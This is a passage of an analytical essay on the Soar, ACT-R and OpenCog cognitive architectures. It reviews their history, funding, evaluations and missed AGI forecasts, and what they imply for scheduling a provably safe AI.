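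Laird uses a small puzzle to show what these additions do. The solver has to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when they last saw that person's sister. Soar rotates the image in its spatial system and recognises "MOM". It then finds the mother's sister in semantic memory and searches episodic memory for the most recent meeting with her. The 1987 list includes neither spatial reasoning nor a memory of past events, so anyone who had estimated the remaining work by counting its six entries would have left out two of the largest jobs.

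Soar's approach to reinforcement learning is particularly relevant to safety. Each learned preference includes a number that estimates future reward, and Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences leave the choice open. A robot's programmers can therefore write a rule that rejects any move leading to a collision, and the robot can learn by trial and error among the remaining moves. This protection depends on how well the rule detects coming collisions, but it works before the robot has learned anything.

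### Simulated pilots for 1997

While the general goal stayed open, the Soar researchers took on a project with a deadline for DARPA, the American military's research agency. They built simulated pilots for Synthetic Theater of War, a simulated battlefield that DARPA was preparing for a training exercise in late October and early November 1997. Work on the pilots began in 1992 at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California. A Soar program called TacAir-Soar flew the jets and propeller aircraft.

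The specification required the pilots to fly their missions without a human operator, react to threats, coordinate with other aircraft, communicate in standard military language and accept new orders in flight. The government also wanted simulated forces that people could not tell from human ones.

Peggy Feldmann, who managed the wider programme for DARPA, and her co-author Muller called its initial requirements "extremely ambitious" in *DARPA STOW Synthetic Forces*, written shortly before the exercise. During development, DARPA added three more requirements for the underlying software, including a coordinate system for a curved earth and a new networking standard, and Britain joined as a partner. To save computing time, the developers let ground vehicles ignore friendly vehicles when checking what they could see, so tanks could not fire on their own side by mistake. They also put off improvements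 to infrared sensors. Neither compromise involved TacAir-Soar, but both show how a programme can meet a fixed date by accepting a simpler product.

*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in the 48-hour exercise. The system was ready about five years after work on it began. By 2022 it had more than 8,000 rules and was still the largest system anyone had built in Soar.

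A second exercise, RoadRunner '98, put the simulated pilots beside human trainees for five days in July 1998. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties. For the first two days the simulated pilots shot down more aircraft than the trainees did, but they were so busy fighting off enemy planes that they could not carry out their own bombing missions. By the end of the week the trainees were protecting them well enough for almost all of them to reach their targets. One human pilot who had lost his leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance.

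That mistake is a single anecdote, and Paul Nielsen worked for the company selling the technology. But the military used TacAir-Soar in real exercises, which is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration.

The team could finish the job partly because air forces write down their doctrine, and the developers could link rules to the documents and expert interviews behind them. Pilots also use a limited set of standard radio phrases. In a demonstration later in 1998, a new pilot needed only about five minutes' training in the vocabulary to lead simulated aircraft into combat by voice. Common sense, Cyc's subject, has no such manual or vocabulary. TacAir-Soar shows that a team can deliver a large rule-based system by a fixed date when the task has clear limits. The five years it took don't indicate how long the general goal would take, because most of its 8,000 rules were knowledge about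 flying military aircraft.

### The contracts and the company

Soar's published reports show military sponsors from the 1980s to the 2010s. The 1987 paper appeared as an interim report under Air Force contract F33615-84-K-1520 (the 84 indicates the fiscal year). DARPA paid for the simulated pilots in the 1990s, and for a year of software improvements from September 2003 under contract F30602-03-2-0261. Laird credits a grant from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, FA9550-18-1-0168, for his 2022 paper. The website also acknowledges the Office of Naval Research. The contract numbers don't show how much each sponsor paid, so they can't be used to calculate a total to compare with Cyc's $200 million.

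Members of the TacAir-Soar effort founded Soar Technology to bring the simulated pilots into military use. Its first customer for them was the Air Force Research Laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, which took part in RoadRunner. All of Cyc moved into Cycorp when it became a company, but Soar's general research stayed in universities, so Soar Technology could serve its customers without changing the original goal.

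After the split, Soar Technology developed its own branch of the software, and in 2004 the university team began merging the two versions. Laird reported that this took much more work than expected, partly because his team had not understood what the company had finished. He still gave July 2005 as the completion date for the remaining work on the new interface and development tools. In the same report he gave no date for fully autonomous human-level robots, writing only that he did not expect to see them "for many years".

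The DARPA-funded work also showed that, more than twenty years after the project began, Soar had no formal specification that the team could check against the program. This matters for safety-first designs because a proof of Soar's behaviour would need such a specification, even though people had designed every part of the program. Researchers had written one in the early 1990s, but it was too low-level and nobody could execute it to compare its behaviour with Soar's. When Laird reported, work on a new, executable version had only just begun, and it had already revealed a few details where the program might depart from the theory. His team had also tracked down serious bugs that appeared only in large systems dealing with changing environments.

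### What other architectures agree on

In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom published the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract specification for human-like minds based on similarities between Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture called Sigma. In the model, a working memory connects perception and action with separate long-term memories for skills and for facts, and behaviour comes from a series of small decisions. Researchers can use the model to record where the architectures agree and to see what each one adds.

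This agreement is less persuasive because some of it comes from borrowing between projects. Laird notes that Soar's method for choosing which fact to retrieve from semantic memory came from ACT-R. The method favours facts that have been used recently or often, or that are linked to what is already in working memory. A new team could still save time by starting from the Common Model instead of designing every memory from scratch, but its design would start with any gaps that all three architectures share.

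### Unfinished after forty years

In 2022 Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he considers important for a human-like agent (he counted 16, but his numbering skips one). He gave eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no". The partials included language, learning and life in a social community. The noes were a sense of self and a broad stock of common-sense knowledge. Newell had rated Soar on nine of the same capabilities in 1990, and none of the three he gave a "no" had become a "yes" by 2022.

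Laird wrote that an optimist would put Soar well past the halfway point, but that after 40 years of working with it, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". One of his two explanations is that researchers tend to treat a few successful examples as proof that a capability works everywhere. He thought that by a stricter standard, many of the capabilities he had rated "yes" would be rated "partial".

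The 1987 paper supports his view. Its main practical example reproduced about a quarter of what a 3,300-rule program for configuring computers could do. Newell and colleagues considered this enough to show that Soar could cover the rest if anyone thought it worth the effort. They may well have been right about that program, but an estimator would expect most of the labour to be in the remaining three-quarters.

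Laird's other explanation is that Soar can't "bootstrap" itself, meaning it can't become broadly capable on its own from its architecture and some initial knowledge. Rosie, the Soar agent that learns from spoken or written instructions, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including Sudoku, and can often learn a task from a single lesson. But it doesn't get very far without close human guidance, a problem Cyc also had.

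Large language models now handle ordinary language and everyday knowledge, two of Soar's gaps, far more broadly than the agents Laird describes. Soar can already load facts into semantic memory from outside sources such as WordNet, a database of word meanings, so a language model could in principle supply more. This would resemble the combination that Lenat and Marcus proposed for Cyc. People could read each fact in Soar's memory, but they could not inspect how the language model produced it.

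## ACT-R, a theory of the mind that yielded a teaching product

ACT-R shares much of its design with Soar, but its main developer, the psychologist John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University, judges it chiefly by how well it matches people's speed and mistakes. It also led to software that taught algebra in ordinary schools, and one of the largest trials in its field measured how much the pupils learned.

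### How ACT-R remembers

ACT-R keeps facts, such as 7 × 8 = 56, in a declarative memory and if-then rules in a procedural memory. If the goal is to multiply two numbers, for example, a rule might request their product from declarative memory. Rules have access only to a few small stores called buffers, which hold things like the current goal, the last fact recalled and whatever the eyes are attending to. ACT-R fires one rule at a time, unlike Soar, which fires every matching rule at once. If several rules match, ACT-R favours the one with the best record of reaching the goal with little effort.

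Each fact has an activation, a number that determines how quickly and reliably ACT-R can recall it. In its basic form the equation is:

A = ln(Σ tₖ^(−d)) + Σ WⱼSⱼ + noise

Here tₖ is the time since the fact's kth use, and d is the rate of forgetting, usually 0.5. The second sum is a boost from context, where Wⱼ is the attention on item j and Sⱼ is the strength of its link to the fact. For example, seeing "7 × 8" helps bring 56 to mind. The last term is random.

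This example ignores context and measures time in days. If the chance of recall is 50% at an activation of −0.69 and the noise has a typical scale of 0.4, practice and delay affect recall as follows.

| Practice | Activation before noise | Chance of recall | Time to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, 1 day ago | 0 | 85% | 1 unit |
| Once, 4 days ago | −0.69 | 50% | 2 units |
| Once, 16 days ago | −1.39 | 15% | 4 units |
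| Four times, all 16 days ago | 0 | 85% | 1 unit |

Four repetitions exactly offset a delay sixteen times as long. Anderson justifies this by arguing that a fact used often and recently is more likely to be needed again, so a well-designed memory should keep it easy to recall and let others fade.

ACT-R can also learn rules. When one rule recalls a fact and a second rule uses it, ACT-R can merge the two into a single rule that no longer needs the recall. Niels Taatgen used this in a model of how children learn the English past tense. The model starts by copying examples such as "live" and "lived", works out a general rule, and for a while applies it to irregular verbs too, as children do when they say "goed". It stops doing this once it has processed the common exceptions often enough to recall them quickly.

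The random term weakens one of the attractions of symbolic AI for safety. An engineer who has read every rule and fact in an ACT-R model can still give only the odds of what it will do next. Anderson wants this because people are unpredictable in the same way, but someone trying to prove a system safe would want to remove the random term.

### What each version replaced

Anderson's first theory, which he published with Gordon Bower in 1973, dealt only with memory for facts. ACT (1976) added rules to explain how people use those facts. It still lacked an adequate account of how people learn rules, or of how activation might work in a brain, and Anderson tried to supply both in ACT* (1983). Over the next ten years he came to think that he could derive the memory equations from memory's task of predicting which facts a person will need. He rebuilt the theory around this idea in 1993 and called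 it ACT-R, where the R stands for "rational".

The ACT theories had mostly ignored seeing, hearing and moving, which became awkward once researchers wanted to model tasks such as driving. In 1998 the researchers borrowed perceptual and motor parts from another architecture, EPIC. At first these parts only passed information in and out, but the researchers then had to redesign the goal and memory components to match. They also dropped the goal stack, an ordered list of suspended goals, because it let models keep track of them more reliably than people do.

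By 2003 Anderson and his colleague Christian Lebiere were matching ACT-R's components to regions of the brain. They assigned the current goal to the frontal cortex, declarative memory to the hippocampus and the rear of the cortex, and the choice of rules to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Brain scans gave some support for this mapping. Hongbin Wang and two colleagues objected that, if it were right, damage to the basal ganglia would stop thought altogether, which it doesn't. Anderson and Lebiere agreed that their diagram left out direct connections between other regions.

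Nobody had said when the final version of the theory would arrive, so none of this counts as slippage. Anderson and Lebiere regarded the versions as successive approximations, and they liked to quote Herbert Simon's remark that he wanted to know of a theory "how it is wrong and how it can be improved". Ordinary science works this way too, provided that each version explains more than the last without becoming so flexible that it could explain any possible result. Two critics, Yingrui Yang and Selmer Bringsjord, thought ACT-R failed this condition because its developers seemed to meet every serious challenge by adding something to it.

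Even if the changes were good science, they would create a lot of extra work for an engineer. The main revisions came after 7, 10 and 5 years. A team that had spent the late 1980s proving things about ACT* would have had to redo much of the work in 1993, and again when ACT-R dropped the goal stack. In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere expected further fundamental changes as they took more account of the brain. A safety-first project that starts from a scientific theory of the mind should therefore allow time for the theory to change.

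### Twelve criteria and a fixed supply of grades

Newell had complained that psychologists studied narrow questions and lost sight of the whole mind. In 1980 and 1990 he listed about a dozen things a complete theory should account for. Anderson and Lebiere turned his lists into twelve criteria, called them the Newell Test, and in 2003 used them to grade ACT-R and "classical connectionism", the main style of neural-network modelling in the 1980s and 1990s.

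| Criterion | ACT-R | Neural networks | Main reason for ACT-R's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Better | Mixed | Can in principle compute anything, with human-like slips |
| Real-time performance | Best | Worse | Predicts how long every step takes |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better | Tunes itself to past experience |
| Vast knowledge | Mixed | Worse | No model with anything near a person's knowledge |
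| Dynamic behaviour | Better | Mixed | Models of driving and air-traffic control |
| Combining knowledge | Mixed | Worse | Only small demonstrations of inference and analogy |
| Natural language | Worse | Better | Fragmentary models |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse | No analysis of subliminal perception |
| Learning | Better | Better | Strong on facts and skills, with much left to do |
| Development in childhood | Worse | Better | Scattered models, no settled position |
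| Evolution | Worst | Worst | Little to say about how the mind evolved |
| Brain | Worse | Best | Partial mapping |

Anderson and Lebiere first gave letter grades to ACT-R alone. Reviewers persuaded them to include neural networks, but they felt it would be wrong to grade their own theory against a rival. So they ranked each theory's results only against that theory's other results, giving each theory one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". These grades therefore can't show which theory is ahead or whether a theory has improved overall. If ACT-R improved equally on all twelve criteria, its grades would stay the same.

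Some of the objections came from people who used the theory. Taatgen thought the test rewarded a theory for covering many topics without penalising it for predicting things that people never do. Prasad Tadepalli argued that an architecture is more like a programming language, in which a modeller can write almost any theory. He also pointed out that any learner with noisy data needs many examples to pick up an exception, so the past-tense model's success with common irregular verbs may owe little to ACT-R. Richard Young suggested asking instead whether the things people find easy are also easy for an architecture. Anderson and Lebiere thought this was better than their own test of flexibility. They also said that accuracy in predicting experimental results, which was missing from Newell's lists, might deserve half the weight.

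Paul Verschure made the objection that matters most for building an AI. He said ACT-R starts with knowledge its modellers put in, and doesn't explain how a mind could acquire that knowledge for itself. Anderson and Lebiere largely agreed, and thought this was where ACT-R compared worst with neural networks. Cyc and Soar also had trouble getting beyond the knowledge their builders supplied.

Verschure then graded his own robot-control architecture on all twelve criteria. He gave it three "bests" and no "worst", so the first other person to use the scale did not keep to its fixed supply of grades. Anderson and Lebiere do not appear to have graded ACT-R again. The nearest thing to a repeat is in the Soar project, where Newell's 1990 ratings and Laird's 2022 ratings both use yes, partial or no and can be compared. A new project that wanted to measure its progress would do better to copy Soar's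 scale, preferably with outsiders giving the grades.

### From rules to algebra lessons

In the 1980s Anderson's group began building computer tutors, partly to test ACT*'s account of how people learn skills. A Cognitive Tutor contains rules for solving a problem correctly and rules for common mistakes. Suppose a pupil has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and writes 3x = 25. The tutor matches this line to a faulty rule, adding 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and can give a hint about that error.

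The tutor also estimates whether the pupil has learned each rule. For example, it might start with a 40% chance that she knows how to subtract from both sides, and assume that pupils who know the rule slip 10% of the time and those who don't guess right 20% of the time. One correct step raises the chance to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75%. If there is also a 20% chance that the step taught her the rule when she didn't already know it, the estimate rises to 80%. A second correct step raises it to about 96%, just over the 95% that the tutors usually require before moving on. This method treats a skill as a set of separate rules, as ACT-R does, but doesn't use the activation equation, so the tutors' success or failure is evidence about only part of the theory.

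In 1993–94, 470 ninth-graders in three Pittsburgh schools used the algebra tutor with a new curriculum and did better on average than comparison classes. A company, Carnegie Learning, then began selling the tutors. By the late 2000s, according to the developers, around half a million American students were using them each year. What Works Clearinghouse (2009), the US Education Department's service for reviewing evidence on teaching, reported a price of about $67.70 per student for the algebra software and textbooks.

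### The RAND trial

The Education Department also paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, $5,999,950 over six years to test whether the algebra course worked in ordinary conditions. RAND matched schools in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to use the course, while the other kept its existing one. The study covered 70 high schools and 76 middle schools in seven states, with nearly 20,000 students, according to Sales, Prihar and colleagues in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*. Other publications give slightly different numbers of schools. Teachers had four days of training, and their classes were meant to spend two days a week on the software and three on group work and other lessons.

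Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second. In the first year the course made no significant difference, and the estimate for high schools was slightly negative. In the second year, high school students using the course scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The Institute of Education Sciences, in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, equates this to moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was similar, but there were fewer students and the result was not statistically significant.

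Even the high-school gain is uncertain. What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016) found that it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for RAND's having tested more than one group, which makes a positive result by chance more likely. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026) does not count either year's difference as significant. Across five algebra studies, the 2016 review found an average improvement of 4 percentile points, with results from −7 to +19. A study of the geometry course in eight Baltimore County high schools found that it lowered scores by 8 points.

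The cause of the second-year gain is also unclear. The trial compared whole courses, so the textbook or the group work could have helped as much as the software. Using the tutor's logs, Sales and Pane (2018) found that students often moved on from a topic without having mastered it, and did so more in the second year, when the effect was larger. This makes it less likely that careful tracking of mastery produced the gain, although teachers may have had good reasons for moving students along. Sales and colleagues found that in its first year the high-school course worsened students' performance on some questions about manipulating algebraic expressions. This harm disappeared in the second year, and students did better on questions about graphs. Teachers' growing experience with the course is a plausible explanation, but the trial can't confirm it.

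The tutor reached Pittsburgh classrooms about ten years after ACT*, and RAND's grant to evaluate it ended in 2013, another twenty years later. By then the product had been on sale for over a decade. A safety-first AI would have to be evaluated before release, so its schedule should include time for evaluation after the system is built.

### Who pays, and what continues

The Office of Naval Research, which funds science useful to the US Navy, has long sponsored ACT-R. Its grant N00014-96-1-C491 supported Anderson and Lebiere's paper on the Newell Test. The tutors also received education funding, and a $25 million centre run by Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh used them to study learning. This money paid more for research on teaching than for the architecture, so we can't use it to compare ACT-R's cost with Cyc's.

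ACT-R is still free, open-source software, now in its seventh major version, and is one of the three architectures behind the Common Model of Cognition. Anderson, who turned 79 in 2026, has never named a result that would complete it. According to Carnegie Learning's *Scientists to Discuss Findings of Rare, Large-Scale Government Study* (2013), the company then belonged to Apollo Group, a for-profit education business. The current version of its tutor is called MATHia. As with Soar Technology, a separate company dealt with the customers, and the researchers could keep revising the theory without disrupting algebra lessons.

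## OpenCog and its dated roadmap to human-level AI

Ben Goertzel, the founder of OpenCog, has been far more willing than Anderson or the Soar group to say when he expects to succeed. He trained as a mathematician, and his 2005 book *Artificial General Intelligence* helped give the field its name. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) recounts that he found the rule-based AI of his youth tedious and thought it absurd to enter by hand everything a human-like mind would need to know. Like Cyc, OpenCog stores knowledge as symbols, but its designers want it to learn most of that knowledge itself.

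### Webmind and Novamente

In the early 1990s Goertzel wrote programs in which patterns were supposed to recognise and combine with other patterns until something like a mind emerged. The programs led to nothing practical, and he couldn't tell whether they were too small or the approach was wrong. He then made a much larger attempt at Webmind, the company he ran in the late 1990s, which planned to spread many software agents across the internet with no central controller. Yudkowsky gave a talk there and told the staff to stop their work. They carried on, but the computers and networks of the time were inadequate for the design, and the company closed in 2001.

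Webmind's successor, Novamente, kept the ideas but reorganized the program. Webmind's main loop had visited each agent in turn and let it do several kinds of thinking. Novamente put the knowledge in one shared store, and its main loop ran each kind of thinking in turn on that store. This suited ordinary computers better, because they keep memory separate from the processor. Novamente produced research papers and a few practical systems, mostly for processing language and signals. In 2008 the team released much of the code as OpenCog.

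By then Goertzel was giving talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". In June 2026 he told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he had also agreed with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level AI by 2029. When Shapira suggested that we hadn't tried hard enough, Goertzel answered, "The species certainly didn't." The two dates are compatible if the earlier one assumed that the world would try hard and the later one assumed it wouldn't. But Goertzel's title doesn't specify how much effort would count as really trying.

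### One graph, several kinds of thinking

The shared store, called the Atomspace, is a graph of nodes joined by links. Both nodes and links are called Atoms. A link can join more than two things, and it can point to another link. To record that Ann believes the cup is on the table, OpenCog can link the cup to the table and then link Ann to that link. Cyc's early frames handled such statements badly. Atoms can also carry numbers, such as a statement's probability and the amount of evidence for it.

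Several processes work on this graph. One is a system of reasoning called Probabilistic Logic Networks, which draws conclusions from uncertain statements. Suppose a robot sees something round and red (A) and wants to know how likely it is to roll (C). It knows how often such things are balls (B) and how often balls roll. The rule for this step is:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × [P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)] / [1 − P(B)]

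Here P(C|A) is the probability of C given A. The first product covers the case where the object is a ball, and the rest covers the case where it isn't. The fraction is the chance that something other than a ball rolls. If 80% of round red things are balls, 90% of balls roll, 10% of all objects are balls and 20% of all objects roll, the fraction is 0.11/0.9, or about 12%, and the answer is 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 74%. The rule assumes that once the robot knows whether the object is a ball, its shape and colour make no further difference. This is false for apples, which aren't balls but roll well because they are round, so the true figure is probably higher.

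The main difficulty with logic of this kind is the number of possible steps. If ten rules apply at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step arguments. OpenCog tries to reduce this number through attention allocation. Atoms earn an artificial currency by being useful, pass some of it to their neighbours and lose it when they are idle, and reasoning concentrates on the Atoms that have the most. If this leaves three rules to consider at each step, only 243 arguments remain. But the robot won't find the answer if it needs one of the discarded rules.

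A third process, evolutionary program learning, generates small programs, tests them, and alters and recombines the best. A robot that can't reason out how to open an unfamiliar jar could try short sequences of pushes and twists and vary whichever moved the lid most. A successful sequence goes into the Atomspace, where the reasoning process can use it too.

The designers call this hoped-for cooperation cognitive synergy. They think the brain gets past difficulties by translating a problem from one kind of memory to another, and they expect OpenCog's processes to help each other in the same way when one gets stuck. That is plausible in the jar example, but errors can also spread from one process to another. One badly estimated probability can direct attention to the wrong Atoms, so that the search starts from the wrong place.

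Synergy also makes the project hard to schedule. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (August 2026), Goertzel considers the possibility that 20 mechanisms working together might perform far better than any 19 of them. If so, a team one component away from success could have as little to show as a team whose design would never work. He expects most good components to improve some measurable ability as soon as they are added, and proposes adding them one at a time. To separate the effects of three mechanisms from the effects of their combinations, he would build eight versions of the system, one for each possible selection of the three. Doing the same for 20 would take 1,048,576 versions. He acknowledges that the mechanisms might not help one another at all.

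### The roadmaps of 2011 and 2014

OpenCog's 2011 roadmap scheduled "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019–2021. A developer defending it at the time said the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough and could be built with existing software and hardware. He acknowledged that the work might take years longer than planned, but thought 20 years would probably be enough with adequate funding. Lenat's team had said much the same about Cyc in 1985.

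Goertzel and Yu (2014), in *From here to AGI*, were franker about the starting point, describing architectures that were only partly implemented and inadequately tested. They proposed developing six applications at once on a single architecture, so that no one application would make the design too specialised. They stressed how hard it was to estimate the time, but projected that the work could "potentially be completed in a decade or less", which means by 2024. That was three years later than the latest date projected in 2011.

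The six applications are more definite goals than general intelligence, so progress on them can be checked. The table shows where each stood in late 2023, when Goertzel and colleagues described the project.

| Application in the 2014 roadmap | Position in late 2023 |
|---|---|
| Characters in video games | A Minecraft assistant under consideration, with a population of virtual agents to follow in a year or two |
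| Mobile robots | Humanoid robots about a metre tall, still at the planning stage |
| Genomics | DNA analysis of flies that live five to eight times longer than usual, and experiments in applying the findings to people |
| Conversation | OpenCog handling some of the meaning and memory for Grace, an eldercare robot that also used large language models |
| Theorem proving | Long chains of reasoning still extremely hard to find |
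| Program learning | A method from the older system, awaiting reimplementation |

The work on conversation and genomics had found some use, though Grace also depended on neural networks. None of the six had come close to the human-level performance that the roadmap expected of all of them together. Two years after the 2011 roadmap's last date for human-level AGI, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their systems lacked many aspects of general intelligence seen in ordinary one-year-old children.

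They also openly acknowledged that the project had failed to attract a large community of volunteers, which had been half the reason for making the code open. Goertzel gave three causes: the software was hard to use, it had no simple and impressive demonstrations for newcomers to build on, and few programmers were interested in AGI.

### Would it keep its goals?

The 2011 roadmap also included plans to review goal stability, meaning whether an AI that rewrites itself would keep its original goals. This review is the part of the plan closest to a safety-first design, but OpenCog has never had a human-level system to review. Goertzel's remarks to Shapira give some idea of the difficulties such a review would involve.

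He thinks a superintelligence might be able to simulate the effects of a change to its own code and reject any change that would alter its goals. A system of roughly human intelligence would find it much harder to model itself and its surroundings that thoroughly, and he has not found a way to prove that such a system would stay stable. Unfortunately, any self-improving AI would have to pass through this stage before becoming a superintelligence.

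Goertzel sees the main difficulty as describing the world formally. He says his own architecture has a concise formal description, but nobody has a workable one for the human world in which an AI's goals would have their effects. Such a description is essentially the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues require for guaranteed safe AI. Goertzel points out that even the far easier job of translating all known mathematics into formal logic is unfinished, and that a friend working on it can't afford enough server time. If he is right, a schedule for a provably safe AI has to include years of work on describing the world, however quickly the team builds the AI itself.

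His team's current precautions are more modest. Its latest agent used to try out changes to its own code while running, but now it makes a copy of itself and tries them on the copy. This should catch a change that immediately breaks the program, but a short trial could easily miss a gradual change in the agent's goals.

### The rewrite called Hyperon

By 2020 OpenCog was too slow and too hard to use. Two of its developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a standard library for neural networks, but OpenCog ran so much more slowly than the networks that the combination was inefficient. The team decided to rebuild nearly everything under the name Hyperon. In an interview that year, Goertzel said he expected the rewrite to take one to two years. He also moved the date for the first convincing demonstration of the approach from 2020 to 2025.

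The most ambitious addition was a programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel had once decided that serious AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because he had seen people set out to build AGI and find 30 years later that they had spent most of their careers on the language. He defends MeTTa by saying that the team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed. Potapov adds that if the reasoning methods were written in an ordinary language such as Python, Hyperon could run them but couldn't reason about them. A MeTTa program is part of the Atomspace, so Hyperon can examine and rewrite its own methods as it would any other knowledge.

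That design should make Hyperon easier for engineers to inspect too, but harder for them to certify, because a proof about the program's behavior may no longer apply once the program has rewritten the relevant part of itself. Soar adds rules to itself as it learns, but the decision cycle that uses them stays fixed, whereas MeTTa is meant to allow much deeper changes.

In October 2023 the team planned an alpha, an early test release, for around the end of March 2024, and one appeared that April. This was about a month later than the 2023 plan and about two years later than the longer of the 2020 estimates. On 13 November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a group of blockchain projects that includes Goertzel's SingularityNET, presented a fuller version, Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1, in Lisbon. The ASI Alliance's *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?* describes this as the first public release.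 If so, the rewrite was more than three years late.

The software released in Lisbon was infrastructure. Mitchell (2025), in *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*, lists faster versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, and a way to write programs in Python and convert them. Goertzel told Mitchell that work remained. The Alliance launched a blockchain network the same day to connect AI agents. A user named Sandra (2025) asked on Hyperon's forum whether the framework would run on that network, and the provisional answer was "not yet". None of this was the convincing demonstration that Goertzel had expected by 2025.

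By June 2026 he thought the infrastructure "basically works", and his team was trying to rebuild a couple of decades' worth of AGI prototypes on top of it. So much of OpenCog's pre-2020 work on logic, attention and evolutionary learning had to be redone.

The part that excited Goertzel most was an agent called OmegaClaw. It began as a compact imitation of OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer. The MeTTa version records in the Atomspace what it did, why it did it and what the user said. Goertzel told Shapira that this was the first time in his AGI career that a practical system was far more capable than he had expected. He added that the improvement did not necessarily show on benchmarks, and that language models supplied many of the agent's abilities. In August he described OmegaClaw as "not yet an AGI".

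That month he and his colleagues discovered that they had no set of tests for measuring progress towards AGI. They sketched one with mazes, a robot garden, mathematical problems and a simulated laboratory. Some of the methods are clever. For instance, if an agent gets lost in a maze, the testers can give it a perfect map. If it then finds its way, its own map was wrong; if not, its planning is at fault. Such tests would have been even more useful in 2011, when the team could have used them to check the roadmap as it worked.

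### Forecasts from 2007 to 2026

| Forecast made | What Goertzel expected | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | Human-level AGI, with a determined effort | about 2017 |
| 2011 | Human-level AGI from OpenCog | 2019–2021 |
| 2014 | Completion of a six-part roadmap to human-level AGI | 2024 |
| 2020 | A first convincing demonstration | 2025 |
| May 2026 | Human-level AGI, as early as 12 to 18 months away but easily 36 to 48 | 2027–2030 |
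| June 2026 | Human-level AGI, most likely in 2029 | 2027–2032 |

Goertzel made the May 2026 forecast in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, an appeal for staff and investors for a new organisation that would develop Hyperon further. A founder looking for money has reason to present the goal as close, though his forecast a month later was not very different.

The entries measure different things. The roadmaps gave dates for OpenCog to reach human-level AI, and the demonstration was a smaller goal. In 2026 Goertzel was mostly forecasting when anyone would build AGI, and he drew on the general growth in computing power as well as his own plans. He believes his group can reach AGI before the large companies. But if one of them built it in 2029, his latest forecast would be right and the OpenCog roadmap would still have failed.

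### What $25 million would have bought

Goertzel mainly blames the missed dates on a lack of money. In the 2020 interview he guessed that AGI might cost $25 million. At Cyc's average of $100,000 per person-year, that sum would pay for 250 person-years, only an eighth of the labour that went into Cyc.

He had already raised more than that. SingularityNET, which he founded in 2017 to build a decentralised network for AI, sold digital tokens that December for about $36 million. Before that, the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) sponsored some of his early work, and Hong Kong grants supported a team of OpenCog developers there from about 2010. SingularityNET also kept a reserve of tokens to pay programmers. In June 2026 Shapira put the total market value of the Alliance's token at $541 million, but that counts everyone's tokens across several merged projects, and Goertzel's researchers could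 not have spent it.

The 2017 buyers were paying for a marketplace and network for AI services, and Goertzel says the organisation has focused largely on decentralised infrastructure, so it would be unfair to say that he had his $25 million and failed to deliver. Half the token money would have given OpenCog $18 million, nearly three-quarters of what he thought the whole job needed, but if OpenCog received only a tenth, or $3.6 million, his complaint would look much stronger. Without knowing the split, nobody can work out what OpenCog achieved per dollar. By the end of 2025, the organisation as a whole had a faster knowledge graph, a new language and a blockchain still in development, and it still had to rebuild the thinking parts of the AI.

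The delay to Hyperon is harder to blame on money than the delay to AGI. Engineers know how to build a database and a programming language, and Goertzel made his one-to-two-year estimate after the token sale, when he presumably had a fair idea of his budget, but the first alpha took about four years. Falling token prices may have slowed the work, but the estimate was probably also too low.

OpenCog's lack of progress was also part of the reason it lacked money. Goertzel told Shapira that governments and companies began trying seriously to build AGI only after ChatGPT startled them. Anybody could see that ChatGPT was useful, and each generation of language models before it had been visibly better than the last. By Goertzel's own account, OpenCog had no demonstrations simple enough to win over volunteer programmers, and it would have had the same difficulty with investors. Even a good design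 will tend to have this problem if its parts are useful only once they all work together.

None of this refutes the claim that OpenCog would have worked with a hundred times the money. The billions of dollars that companies have spent since 2022 went mainly into neural networks, so that spending doesn't test the claim either. Still, anyone estimating a schedule for a safety-first project with a similar design should allow for it being short of money for most of its life.

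### Diminishing returns and GPT-6 Astra

In 2020 Goertzel also predicted that neural networks would meet diminishing returns as companies made them larger. In May 2026 he wrote that this had happened over the last two generations of models, and that using ten times as much computing power for training now only about doubled performance on benchmarks.

Even if those figures are right, they only show that progress is getting more expensive. At that rate, a company could make its models eight times as good by using a thousand times the computing power. Whether progress continued would depend on whether anybody could keep paying for that computing power. Doubling a benchmark score is also an odd measure of ability, because a model that already scores 60% can't double its score.

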